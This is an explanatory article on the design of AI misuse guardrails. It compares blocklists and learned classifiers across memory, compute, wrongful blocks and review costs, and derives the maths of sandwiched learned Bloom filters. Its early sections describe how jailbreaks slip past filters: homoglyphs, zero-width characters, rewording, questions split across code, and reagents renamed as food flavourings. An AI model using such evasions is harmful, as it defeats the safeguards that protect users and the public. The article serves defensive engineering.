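# Dividing a fixed budget between blocklists and learned classifiers in AI misuse guardrails

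## What do blocklists and learned classifiers do in a guardrail?

A guardrail is the set of filters that screen an AI model's inputs and outputs. Developers also train the model to decline harmful requests, but trained models still answer some of them. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) sent 720 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model answered 527 of them without a filter and 17 with one.

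Guardrails commonly combine blocklists and learned classifiers. A blocklist is a stored set of known harmful prompts or strings, and the guardrail blocks any request that matches an entry. A learned classifier is a trained model that scores requests for harm and flags those above a threshold. A sensible split of a fixed budget between the two depends on which harmful requests each filter catches that the other misses.

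### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) from a public forum. A program receives it as a sequence of character codes, and many different sequences look identical on screen. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", for example, have different codes. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, uses the standard term for such look-alikes, homoglyphs. A zero-width character has a code but no visible shape. Swapping in a homoglyph or adding a zero-width character stops the prompt from exactly matching a blocklist entry, so a careful guardrail first normalises the text, rewriting the variants into one standard form.

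*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-written text, normalises text by removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and then applying NFKC, a Unicode standard that converts variant forms of a character to the plain one. After an attack with zero-width characters, this restored 97% of documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the originals. Normalisation was much less effective against an attack that swapped words as well as letters, where detection recovered to between 16% and 91% of its level on clean text. It cannot undo rewording, which is an important limit for any filter that relies on exact matches.

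The guardrail then compares the cleaned text with its blocklist. Entries can be whole prompts or much shorter. In Microsoft's *Quickstart* for its Azure AI Content Safety service, an entry is either a single term, such as "bleed", or a regular expression, a pattern that can match several spellings. One sample pattern matches both "bias" and "b1a$".

If nothing on the list matches, the classifier gives the request a score, often between 0 and 1. The simplest rule blocks every request that scores at or above one threshold. Other designs use more grades, such as a Microsoft filter with four severity levels for each of four harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardChain, a pipeline whose classifier blocks requests that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and passes anything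 in between to a larger model.

A request that passes these checks reaches the AI model, which may still refuse it. If the model answers, a last filter can check the output before the user sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats this output check as the final point of enforcement, useful even when an attack has already influenced the model's behaviour.

Some attacks make it hard to judge the prompt or the answer on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to a filter that had not read the question. The team's classifier, built at Anthropic, reads the prompt first, then reads the answer alongside it, a batch of words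 at a time, as the model writes.

### Counting the errors

A false positive, or wrongful block, is a benign request that the guardrail blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a filter catches. Cognetti and Krishnamachari give counts for all of these in their test. Their classifier, Jev, returns a probability that a prompt is harmful, and they set the threshold at 0.50.

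| | Blocked by the classifier | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 698 | 22 (misses) | 720 |
| Benign prompts | 24 (false positives) | 226 | 250 |

Recall here is 698/720, or 96.9%, and the false positive rate is 24/250, or 9.6%. The language model itself refused five of the 22 missed prompts, which leaves the 17 answers mentioned above.

Both rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Jev caught 517 of the 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It caught 181 of the 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, a recall of 90.5%. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones in similar language. The benign prompts also came from XSTest, which is designed to expose filters that overreact to alarming words, so the 9.6% rate applies to deliberately hard cases. On Anthropic's ordinary traffic, Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of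 0.05%, with a different classifier that screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Raising the threshold blocks fewer benign prompts but lets more harmful ones through. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised it to 0.765, refusals of benign prompts fell from 27 to 10 (both figures include three refusals by the language model itself), and the share of harmful prompts that got an answer rose from 2.4% to 4.6%.

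No threshold would have prevented both errors. The harmless question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 and "How do I snipe a local politician?" scored 0.47, so any threshold low enough to block the second also blocks the first. Operators therefore tend to choose an acceptable rate of wrongful blocks and then measure recall at that rate. In their early experiments, for example, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paid people to attack the system.

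### What each filter can catch

A match on a blocklist of whole prompts is about as certain as evidence gets in this field, because someone has already judged that exact text harmful and the operator can point to the entry. If a request doesn't match, the operator learns only that nobody has listed its exact wording. A user can change a few words in a listed prompt and it will no longer match its entry.

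A blocklist with short entries is effectively a crude classifier. It catches more harmful requests than a list with longer entries, but also blocks more harmless ones. The entry "bleed" will catch violent requests that nobody has seen before, along with a first-aid question about how long a cut should bleed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of guardrails and of the filters that developers use to clean training text, found that a blocklist of sexual vocabulary removes any text that contains one of its terms, whatever the context.

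A learned classifier can flag text that resembles nothing on any list. The same audit ran three guardrail classifiers on 257,210 sentences that none of its training-data filters had flagged, and each classifier marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Much of this was because the classifiers and filters cover different subjects. For example, 68.6% of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters do not look for. Some of the verdicts may also be false alarms, since a classifier can wrongly mark any input as safe or unsafe.

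Classifiers vary widely in how well they generalise to new attacks. Majhi and colleagues trained eight classifiers to spot jailbreaks and compared their recall on attacks from familiar sources and from five sources held back from training. The recall of a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies fell from 95.5% to 27.0%. That of a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2, a language model with two billion parameters, fell from 97.1% to 66.5%. Only one of the eight, a small neural model named Mamba-130M, kept its recall on the unfamiliar attacks, at 97.5%. An operator therefore can't assume that a learned classifier will handle novel attacks, and has to test it on attacks that its training data did not contain.

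Some operators already use blocklists and classifiers for separate jobs. OpenAI, for example, uses hash matching to find known child sexual abuse material and a classifier to find material that may be new. A hash is a short number computed from a file or text. The same input always produces the same number, so a system can recognise an item without keeping a copy of it.

### How a Bloom filter stores a list

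A Bloom filter takes the idea of hashing further. It is a compact bit array that never misses a stored key but sometimes reports an item that nobody stored. A key is an item in the set that a filter is built to recognise, here a listed prompt. The closest mathematical treatment of the budget question concerns learned Bloom filters, which combine this structure with a classifier, so its workings are worth following in detail. Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, set out the construction:

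1. Start with an array of *m* bits, all 0.
2. Choose *k* hash functions, each of which turns any text into one position in the array.
3. For each of the *n* keys, compute its *k* positions and set those bits to 1. A bit that is already 1 stays 1.
4. To look up an item, compute its *k* positions. If any of those bits is 0, the item is not in the set. If all of them are 1, the filter reports a match.

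Consider a filter with an array of ten bits and three hash functions. One stored key sets bits 1, 4 and 7, and another sets bits 2, 4 and 9. A query that hashes to positions 4, 6 and 9 is certainly not a stored key, because bit 6 is 0. A query that hashes to 1, 2 and 9 is not a stored key either, but the filter wrongly reports a match because the two keys together set all three bits. The filter never misses a stored key, because all of that key's bits were set when it was stored.

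In Bloom filter theory, a false positive is any item that the filter matches even though it isn't in the stored set, whether or not the item is benign. An unlisted harmful prompt that matches is therefore a false positive too.

Storing *n* keys in a Bloom filter with *m* bits and *k* hash functions takes *kn* hash operations, and each has a 1 − 1/*m* chance of not setting a given bit. The probability that the bit is still 0 after all of them is (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), or roughly e^(−*kn*/*m*). An item outside the set is a false positive if all *k* of its bits are 1, so the false positive rate is about (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

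Extra hash functions give more chances to hit a 0, but they also fill the array with 1s faster. The best value is *k* = ln 2 × *m*/*n*, at which half the bits are 1 and the rate is (1/2)^*k*. Writing *j* for the number of bits per key, *m*/*n*, this becomes

false positive rate ≈ α^*j*, with α = (1/2)^(ln 2) ≈ 0.6185.

With 8 bits per key the rate is 0.6185^8, or about 2.1%. With 16 bits it is about 0.05%. The formula does not depend on prompt length, so a million keys at 8 bits each take one megabyte whether each prompt is a line or a page. A sorted list of a million hashes needs about 40 bits per entry to keep the chance of wrongly matching an unlisted item to at most one in a million.

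*A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) points out that a Bloom filter's false positive rate holds for any set of distinct queries chosen independently of the hash functions. A classifier has no such guarantee, because its false positive rate depends on how closely the queries resemble what it learned to flag. The Bloom filter's guarantee no longer applies if an adversary obtains the hash functions or the finished array and uses them to search for items that produce false matches.

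Deleting a key from a Bloom filter is harder than adding one, because clearing its bits may make the filter miss another key that shares them. The counting Bloom filter allows deletion by replacing each bit with a small counter. Broder and Mitzenmacher report that four bits per counter are enough for most uses.

### Two ways to place a list before a classifier

The consequences of a wrong match depend on what the guardrail does next. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and a blocklist stored in a Bloom filter with 8 bits per key contains 60 of them. All 60 match, but so do about 212 of the 9,900 benign requests and about one of the 40 unlisted harmful ones, by accident. The guardrail can apply either of two quite different rules to the resulting split of about 273 matches and 9,727 non-matches.

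**Match means block, otherwise continue.** This is the usual blocklist rule. The guardrail blocks the 273 matches and sends the other 9,727 requests to the classifier, which can still catch the 39 harmful requests that the list missed. But the list also blocks 212 innocent users, and the classifier can't correct those mistakes because those requests never reach it. An operator using this rule will want exact matching, or at least an exact lookup to confirm each Bloom filter match.

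Microsoft's service has a setting for the rule, "haltOnBlocklistHit". GuardChain's first stage, a set of text patterns, works roughly the same way. On familiar attacks, it settled 18% of prompts before the classifier ran. But Majhi and colleagues also found that F1, a score that combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct, fell from 0.968 for the classifier alone to 0.909 with the patterns in front. The drop could come from wrong matches that no later stage could reverse.

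**The blocklist releases requests that don't match and sends matches to the classifier.** Mitzenmacher uses a Bloom filter this way and calls it the initial filter. In the example, the guardrail releases 9,727 requests at once, and the classifier examines only the other 273. The 212 accidental matches now get one extra check each, and most of those users will get their answer. But the 39 unlisted harmful requests go to the AI model without a classifier check.

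Web browsers have used this second rule for years. Google's Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous websites, has a *Local List Mode* in which the browser stores the first four bytes of the hash of each listed address. If the hash of the address a user wants to visit starts with any of these prefixes, the browser contacts Google's server. Otherwise, the procedure returns "SAFE" without contacting the server.

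A blocklist misses threats too new to be on it. Google (2024) reported that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, but Chrome updated its local list every 30 to 60 minutes, so many harmful pages opened normally. Google therefore moved the standard check to a list on its own server, which can include a site as soon as Google discovers it. That list still holds only sites Google has confirmed as unsafe, so Chrome's optional Enhanced protection mode adds machine-learning models to detect others.

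## Which budget is being divided?

When an operator runs a blocklist and a classifier together, "filtering budget" can mean any of four limited resources: memory, computation (and the delay it causes), users' tolerance for wrongful blocks, or staff time for reviewing entries and labels. The two filters use these resources in very different proportions, so a split that makes sense for one resource can be meaningless for another.

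### Memory

The false positive formula for Bloom filters, α^*j*, also gives the size of filter needed for a target rate *p*. Setting α^*j* = *p* and solving for *j* gives

bits per key = ln(1/*p*) / (ln 2)².

For a rate of one in a million this is 13.82/0.480, or about 28.8 bits. A million prompts therefore take 3.6 MB.

A classifier with 129 million parameters, about the size of the Mamba-130M model that Majhi and colleagues tested, takes about 258 MB at 16 bits per parameter, 72 times as much as the blocklist. The larger Gemma-2 model in the same tests has about 2.6 billion parameters, despite the "2B" in its name, and needs about 5.2 GB. Deleting the whole blocklist would free enough space to add 1.8 million parameters to the smaller classifier, an increase of 1.4%.

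Real lists are often much shorter than a million entries. Majhi and colleagues pooled nine public sources of jailbreaks and other test prompts and had 43,523 prompts after removing duplicates, 55% of them malicious. A Bloom filter with the same one-in-a-million false-positive rate could hold the roughly 24,000 malicious prompts in 86 kilobytes.

With so much memory to spare, an operator may not need a Bloom filter. Storing a full 256-bit hash of each blocklisted prompt makes accidental matches practically impossible, and a million hashes take 32 MB, an eighth of the small classifier's size. Memory matters more when the list has to be stored on users' devices, as Chrome's local list is, or when it has billions of entries. Neither is typical of a guardrail on an AI company's servers.

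### Computation and delay

In a cascade, a cheap first stage examines every request and passes some of them to a costlier second stage. The average cost per request is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each stage once and *e* is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on.

In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives *C* = 0.33*c*₂ + 0.10*c*₂ = 0.43*c*₂, less than half the cost of sending everything to the second stage. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so halving its cost would cut the total by about 38%, while halving the escalation rate would cut it by only about 12%.

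In Majhi and colleagues' tests, the cheapest transformer classifier cost 45 times as much per request as a support vector machine, a simple classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. At that ratio, a transformer used as the second stage accounts for most of the cost once more than one request in 45 reaches it.

The same formula gives the average delay, but requests that escalate wait for both stages. Majhi and colleagues put the delay from a classifier on a graphics processor at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. An operator can save time by running both stages at once, but then every request costs *c*₁ + *c*₂.

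A blocklist takes very little compute to run as a first stage, so the saving depends almost entirely on *e*. In the earlier hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 60 of the 100 harmful ones were listed. If the list blocks exact matches and the classifier examines everything else, *e* is 99.4% and the list saves 0.6% of the classifier's compute. If the guardrail instead sends only Bloom filter matches to the classifier and releases everything else, *e* falls to 2.7% and the saving is about 97%, but 39 harmful requests go unexamined.

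### Wrongful blocks

When either of two filters can block a request, their wrongful blocks roughly add up. If the filters have false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and make their mistakes independently, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂.

With rates of 0.05% and 0.10%, the sum is 0.15%, and the last term subtracts only five requests in ten million. The combined rate is lower if the filters tend to block the same innocent requests, but it is always between the larger of the two rates and their sum.

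This rule doesn't cover a cascade in which the second stage has to confirm a flag before anyone is refused. Cunningham and colleagues could let their first stage flag a tenth of traffic because a flag only led to another check.

A small block rate still affects a lot of people. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.05% block rate means 5,000 refusals. How many of those are mistakes depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful requests a day. If the guardrail catches 900 of them, the other 4,100 refusals (82%) are mistakes, even though the false positive rate is only 0.04%.

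Operators run into this limit in practice. The previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which would be 38,000 requests a day at this volume, and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues write that these figures made the system less practical to deploy, and they name refusal rates and computing costs as the main constraints on guardrails in production.

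The operator's design determines how much of the allowance a blocklist uses. A Bloom filter that blocks on a match would wrongly block about 214,000 of the 10 million requests at 8 bits per key, but only about ten at 28.8 bits per key. For a list of a million prompts, the larger filter needs 2.6 MB more memory, so the operator has little reason to tolerate accidental matches.

More memory can't fix a badly chosen blocklist entry, however. If a short term on the list appears innocently in 0.02% of requests, it causes 2,000 wrongful blocks a day. An operator who will accept only 5,000 wrongful blocks a day then has to raise the classifier's threshold to compensate, so the classifier misses more attacks.

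### Staff time

A million-prompt list takes only 3.6 MB to store, but someone has to decide that each entry belongs there. If a reviewer spends one minute on each prompt, the work takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years full-time.

Classifiers also require people to label training examples and check decisions. At the same pace, reviewing 5,000 refusals a day would take 83 hours of work daily, or about ten full-time people. Most operators could review a random sample instead. Reading 200 refusals takes a little over three hours and estimates the share of wrongful blocks to within about five percentage points.

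Misses are far harder to find by sampling. In the example above, the guardrail allows almost 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Someone reading allowed requests at random would find about one harmful request in every 100,000, or about one for every 1,700 hours of work. This helps explain why developers pay people to attack their guardrails and count the attacks that succeed. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' guardrails.

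Language models can now do much of the first reading. *Amazon Bedrock*, a price page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an OpenAI model that judges text against a written policy. The price is $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each judgement takes 1,200 input tokens, including the policy, and 300 output tokens, judging a million prompts costs $144.

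For comparison, AWS charges $0.21 for each model-evaluation task that a customer's own staff complete, so a million tasks would cost $210,000 plus wages. A cheap first pass by a model leaves people far fewer prompts to read. The model's labels will contain errors, so people still have to check the doubtful cases and handle users' complaints.

### What cloud providers charge

Many operators rent their filters, and providers price the two kinds differently. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering service, word filters and regular-expression filters are free. Content filters, which use learned models, cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. Filtering for denied topics, which the customer describes, costs another $0.15 per 1,000 text units.

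Azure AI Content Safety is Microsoft's equivalent. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*, which uses the product's newer name, lists charges per 1,000 text records, each up to 1,000 characters, with 5,000 records a month free and no separate charge for blocklists. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs gives the current rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records.

The limits on lists come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* and *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, and from Microsoft's blocklist guide. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives the request rate for Azure. The last row of the table is calculated from the listed prices, leaving out free allowances and discounts.

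| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a custom word list | Free | No separate charge |
| Maximum entries | 10,000 per list | 10,000 across all lists |
| Maximum entry length | 100 characters; three words in the web console | 128 characters |
| Price of learned content filter, per 1,000 units | $0.15 | $0.38 |
| Default request limit | 100 a second in the main regions | 1,000 per 10 seconds |
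| Learned filter on 10 million short prompts a day | $1,500 | $3,800 |

Ten million requests a day average 116 a second, so this hypothetical operator would need to ask either provider for a higher limit. Both accept requests for an increase, but AWS does not raise its limits on the number or length of list entries.

Those limits rule out a list of whole jailbreaks, because a prompt that runs to several paragraphs won't fit in 128 characters or three words. The hosted lists suit short terms, so a free word list can wrongly block many prompts. An operator who wants to match whole prompts has to run the lookup separately, which takes very little memory or computation.

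Hosted lists do have the advantage of being quick to update. Microsoft's guide says that an edit usually takes effect within five minutes, so staff can block a newly reported phrase or remove an entry that is causing trouble the same morning.

Because of the price gap, an operator hardly divides money between the two filters. Deleting a 10,000-entry list from Amazon's service frees no money for classification. On Azure, the list runs as part of a paid request, and Microsoft bills for the records a customer submits, so stopping the analysis after a list match appears to save time but no money. The operator could check its own list first and never submit the matches, but if those made up 0.6% of traffic, it would save only about $23 out of $3,800 a day. Amazon's zero price for lookups fits with how little computation they need, though Amazon could be recovering their cost through other charges.

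Learned filters can add a little or a lot to the cost of an exchange, depending on the model they protect. In one of AWS's pricing examples, a chatbot receives 200-character questions and gives 1,500-character answers, which AWS bills as three text units per exchange. Screening both the question and the answer with content filters costs $0.00045. At about four characters per token, the exchange itself costs about $0.0058 on Claude Sonnet 5, at the standard price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so screening adds about 8%. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the same exchange costs about $0.0005, so screening adds almost 90%. An operator with a cheap model therefore has a much stronger reason to use a cascade.

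Prices for learned filters have also fallen. AWS announced an 80% cut for content filters in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), which implies an earlier price of $0.75 per 1,000 units. Microsoft launched its service at $0.75 per 1,000 records (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023) and now charges about half that. Google is cheaper still for short prompts because it charges by the token. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month, or about $50 a day for 10 million prompts of 200 characters. The services differ in what they detect and how well, so the cheapest may not be the best value.

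The theory of learned Bloom filters is about how to divide a fixed number of bits so that the fewest unlisted items match by accident. This is useful when memory is scarce, but an operator whose 24,000 known attacks fit in 86 kilobytes would save a trivial amount of storage even with a perfect division. Most operators instead need to decide how to use a few thousand refusals a day, a limited computing budget and a small team's working hours to stop as many harmful requests as possible, including those that nobody has listed.

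## What does the theory of sandwiched learned filters say?

When memory is the scarce resource, the Bloom filter behind the classifier should get a fixed number of bits per key, and the rest of the memory should go to a Bloom filter in front. The fixed number depends only on the share of keys the classifier misses and the share of other items it wrongly flags.

### The learned Bloom filter

A plain Bloom filter needs as much memory for a million phishing addresses as for a million random strings, although phishing addresses tend to resemble one another. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to exploit this resemblance. They train a classifier to tell keys (items in the stored set) from non-keys and pick a threshold. Any item that scores at or above the threshold counts as a member of the set. The rest go to a backup Bloom filter, which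 holds only the keys the classifier misses. The classifier and the backup filter together form a learned Bloom filter.

The team tried this on 1.7 million phishing addresses from Google's transparency report. The non-keys were a mixture of random legitimate addresses and whitelisted ones that could be mistaken for phishing pages. A plain Bloom filter with a 1% false positive rate needs 2.04 MB for this list. The classifier, a small neural network that reads an address character by character, took 0.026 MB. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-keys, it missed 55% of the phishing addresses. The backup filter therefore had to hold 935,000 keys, and the whole structure took 1.31 MB, 36% less than the plain filter.

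A classifier that misses more than half the keys can still save a good deal of memory. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) give the intuition in *Algorithms with Predictions*. If a classifier recognises half the set, the backup filter needs to be only about half as big as a full Bloom filter. The combination then uses less memory than the full filter as long as the classifier is smaller than the space saved.

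The memory saving shrinks when the operator wants fewer false positives. For an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, Kraska and colleagues had to raise the classifier's threshold, which made it miss 76% of the keys. Total memory fell from 3.06 MB to 2.59 MB, or 15%.

None of this costs the Bloom filter its main guarantee, that it never misses a stored key. The reason lies in the order of construction:

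1. Fix the list of keys, train the classifier and choose the threshold.
2. Run every key through the finished classifier and note which ones score below the threshold.
3. Store exactly those keys in the backup filter.

Every key now either scores above the threshold or sits in the backup filter, so the structure detects it even if the classifier is useless. If the classifier missed every key, the backup filter would hold the whole list. The operator would have wasted some memory, but the structure would still detect every key.

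The guarantee holds only while the classifier stays unchanged, as Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii point out. Retraining can lower the score of a key that the classifier used to recognise, and the structure then misses that key because it isn't in the backup filter. After each retraining, someone has to run the full list through the new classifier and build a new backup filter. They need to have kept the original list, because keys can't be read back out of a Bloom filter.

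Adding a key is easier. If the structure doesn't already report the new key, the operator adds it to the backup filter. Each addition raises the false positive rate by more than it would in an ordinary Bloom filter, because the backup filter is smaller. Deleting a key doesn't work, because the classifier will go on flagging it, now as a false positive.

### Adding a filter in front

In the design of Kraska and colleagues, no later step corrects the classifier when it wrongly flags a non-key. Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Filter* that the false positive rate of the whole structure therefore can't fall below the classifier's. If the classifier flags 1% of non-keys, no amount of memory in the backup filter will bring the total rate below 1%.

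Mitzenmacher (2018), in *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching*, showed how to get below this floor by adding an initial filter before the classifier and keeping the backup filter after it. The initial filter releases every item that doesn't match it. It holds all the keys, so every key goes on to the classifier and the guarantee still holds.

To find the best division of memory, Mitzenmacher uses a model with these quantities:

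- *m* is the number of keys. (In the earlier formula for a Bloom filter, *m* was the number of bits.)
- *F*ₚ is the share of non-keys that the classifier wrongly flags.
- *F*ₙ is the share of keys that the classifier misses.
- *b* is the memory for the two Bloom filters, in bits per key. The initial filter gets *b*₁ of these bits and the backup filter gets *b*₂, so *b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂.

This calculation leaves out the classifier's own memory for now. A Bloom filter with *j* bits per stored key has a false positive rate of α^*j*, with α ≈ 0.6185. The initial filter stores all *m* keys at *b*₁ bits each, so its rate is α^(*b*₁). The backup filter has *b*₂ × *m* bits but stores only *F*ₙ × *m* keys, so it has *b*₂/*F*ₙ bits per key and a rate of α^(*b*₂/*F*ₙ).

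A non-key becomes a false positive only if it gets through the initial filter by accident and then either the classifier flags it or the backup filter matches it. The overall rate is therefore

*R* = α^(*b*₁) × [*F*ₚ + (1 − *F*ₚ) × α^(*b*₂/*F*ₙ)].

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that non-keys that pass the initial filter are no more likely than other non-keys to be misclassified as keys. This is reasonable because accidental matches depend on random hash functions, not on what an item looks like.

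Since *b*₂ = *b* − *b*₁, the rate depends on a single unknown:

*R* = *F*ₚ α^(*b*₁) + (1 − *F*ₚ) α^(*b*/*F*ₙ) α^(*b*₁(1 − 1/*F*ₙ)).

Its derivative with respect to *b*₁ is

ln α × [*F*ₚ α^(*b*₁) − (1 − *F*ₚ)(1/*F*ₙ − 1) α^(*b*/*F*ₙ) α^(*b*₁(1 − 1/*F*ₙ))].

Setting this to zero and dividing by α^(*b*₁) leaves

α^(*b*₂/*F*ₙ) = *F*ₚ / [(1 − *F*ₚ)(1/*F*ₙ − 1)],

and taking logarithms to base α gives the result:

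**optimal *b*₂ = *F*ₙ × log_α { *F*ₚ / [(1 − *F*ₚ)(1/*F*ₙ − 1)] }.**

This point is a minimum because *R* is a sum of two exponential curves in *b*₁, and such a sum has only one turning point, at the bottom.

The optimal backup filter size, *b*₂, does not depend on the total budget *b*. Any memory beyond *b*₂ should therefore go to the initial filter. If the budget is smaller than *b*₂, the backup filter should get all of it and the operator should omit the initial filter.

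### Why the backup filter stops growing

Extra memory in the initial filter reduces every kind of false positive, because every non-key has to get past that filter first. Extra memory in the backup filter reduces only the false positives that the backup filter itself causes, but it reduces them quickly because the backup filter has fewer keys to store.

For a classifier with *F*ₚ = 0.01 and *F*ₙ = 0.5, the backup filter holds half the keys. Adding one bit per key to the initial filter always removes 38% of all false positives. Adding the same number of bits to the backup filter instead gives it two more bits per stored key, which removes 62% of its false positives.

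When the backup filter has no memory, it matches everything and causes 99% of the false positives. Adding a bit there removes about 61% of the total, well above the 38% from adding it to the initial filter. As the backup filter gets more memory, its share of the false positives falls. Once it causes only as many as the classifier does, another whole bit there would remove just 31% of the total, so the bit is better used in the initial filter.

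For any classifier, the balance point comes when the backup filter's share of the remaining false positives equals *F*ₙ, the share of keys it has to store. A small amount of memory produces a proportional reduction 1/*F*ₙ times as large in the backup filter as in the initial filter, but it reduces only some of the false positives. At a share of *F*ₙ, the two effects cancel. Further bits in the initial filter then reduce both kinds of false positive in the same proportion, so the shares stay the same and memory never becomes more effective in the backup filter again.

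### The numbers for one classifier

The values *F*ₚ = 0.01 and *F*ₙ = 0.5 are Mitzenmacher's own example, chosen to be close to the results of Kraska and colleagues. The formula gives

optimal *b*₂ = 0.5 × log_α(1/99) = 0.5 × 9.56 = 4.78 bits per key.

With a budget of 8 bits per key, that leaves 3.22 bits for the initial filter. Other divisions of the same 8 bits do worse:

| Backup filter (bits per key) | Initial filter (bits per key) | False positive rate |
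|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.14% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.87% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.46% |
| 4.78 | 3.22 | 0.43% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.50% |
| 8 | 0 | 1.05% |

The top row is the same as having no classifier, because a backup filter with no memory accepts everything the classifier rejects. The bottom row is the original learned Bloom filter. The best division produces less than half as many false positives as the original design and a fifth as many as a plain Bloom filter.

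Some of the paper's numbers differ from these. It gives the optimal *b*₂ as "≈ 6", but its own formula yields 4.78. Its false positive rates for the sandwich, 0.005012 at 8 bits and 0.001917 at 10 bits, come from using a 6-bit backup filter. The true optimum gives about 0.0043 and 0.0016. For the design without an initial filter at 8 bits, the paper prints 0.010045, but the formula gives about 0.01045.

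These slips don't affect the derivation, and the curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, so using 6 bits instead of 4.78 raises the false positive rate by only 18%. Mitzenmacher's earlier note on sandwiching uses the same example with a more compact type of filter and α = 1/2, and its figures are correct. In that example, the optimal backup filter uses about 3.3 bits per key, and at 8 bits the initial filter cuts the false positive rate from 1.0015% to 0.078%.

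The benefit of the initial filter grows with the budget. The figures below again use α ≈ 0.6185 and leave out the classifier's memory.

| Budget (bits per key) | Best division (initial + backup) | Plain Bloom filter | Learned filter without an initial filter | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 4 | 14.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 3.22 + 4.78 | 2.1% | 1.05% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 5.22 + 4.78 | 0.82% | 1.01% | 0.16% |
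| 16 | 11.22 + 4.78 | 0.046% | 1.00% | 0.009% |

At 10 bits per key, the original learned filter is worse than a plain Bloom filter, even if the classifier takes up no memory. The original learned filter's false positive rate can't fall below 1%, while the rate for a plain or sandwiched filter can keep falling as memory is added.

The initial filter also lets an operator set a lower threshold for the classifier. In the phishing test, Kraska and colleagues reached an overall false positive rate of 0.1% by raising the threshold until the classifier missed 76% of the keys. With an initial filter, they could have kept the lower threshold, at which the classifier missed 55% of keys and wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-keys. By Mitzenmacher's formula, the total size would then have been about 2.33 MB instead of 2.59 MB, which would have raised the saving over a plain Bloom filter from 15% to 24%.

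The initial filter also reduces how often the classifier runs. At 8 bits per key it passes only 21% of non-keys to the classifier, and at 10 bits only 8%. Every item now needs an extra set of hash operations and memory lookups, but these take little computation compared with a neural network, so the sandwich should usually use less computation overall when most queries are non-keys.

### Better and worse classifiers

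The formula gives a positive *b*₂ only if the classifier carries some information about the keys. Because α is less than 1, the logarithm is positive exactly when the fraction inside it is less than 1, which means

*F*ₚ*F*ₙ < (1 − *F*ₚ)(1 − *F*ₙ).

Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling *F*ₚ*F*ₙ leaves *F*ₚ + *F*ₙ < 1, so the classifier must flag a larger share of keys (1 − *F*ₙ) than of non-keys (*F*ₚ). A coin toss flags half of each, so its *F*ₚ and *F*ₙ sum to 1, and the optimal split gives the backup filter no bits and the initial filter all of them. The structure is then a plain Bloom filter that gains nothing from the classifier.

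The next table applies the formula to six classifiers. The last column shows how many more bits per key a plain Bloom filter would need to match the sandwich's false positive rate. These values hold as long as the budget is large enough for an initial filter. In the worked example, the difference is 3.36 bits, because the sandwich has 0.199 times the false positives of a plain filter and α^3.36 = 0.199.

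| Non-keys wrongly flagged (*F*ₚ) | Keys missed (*F*ₙ) | Optimal backup filter (bits per key) | Memory saved before counting the classifier (bits per key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.4 | 7.95 |
| 1% | 50% | 4.8 | 3.36 |
| 1% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 7.2 | 5.75 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8.8 | 0.76 |
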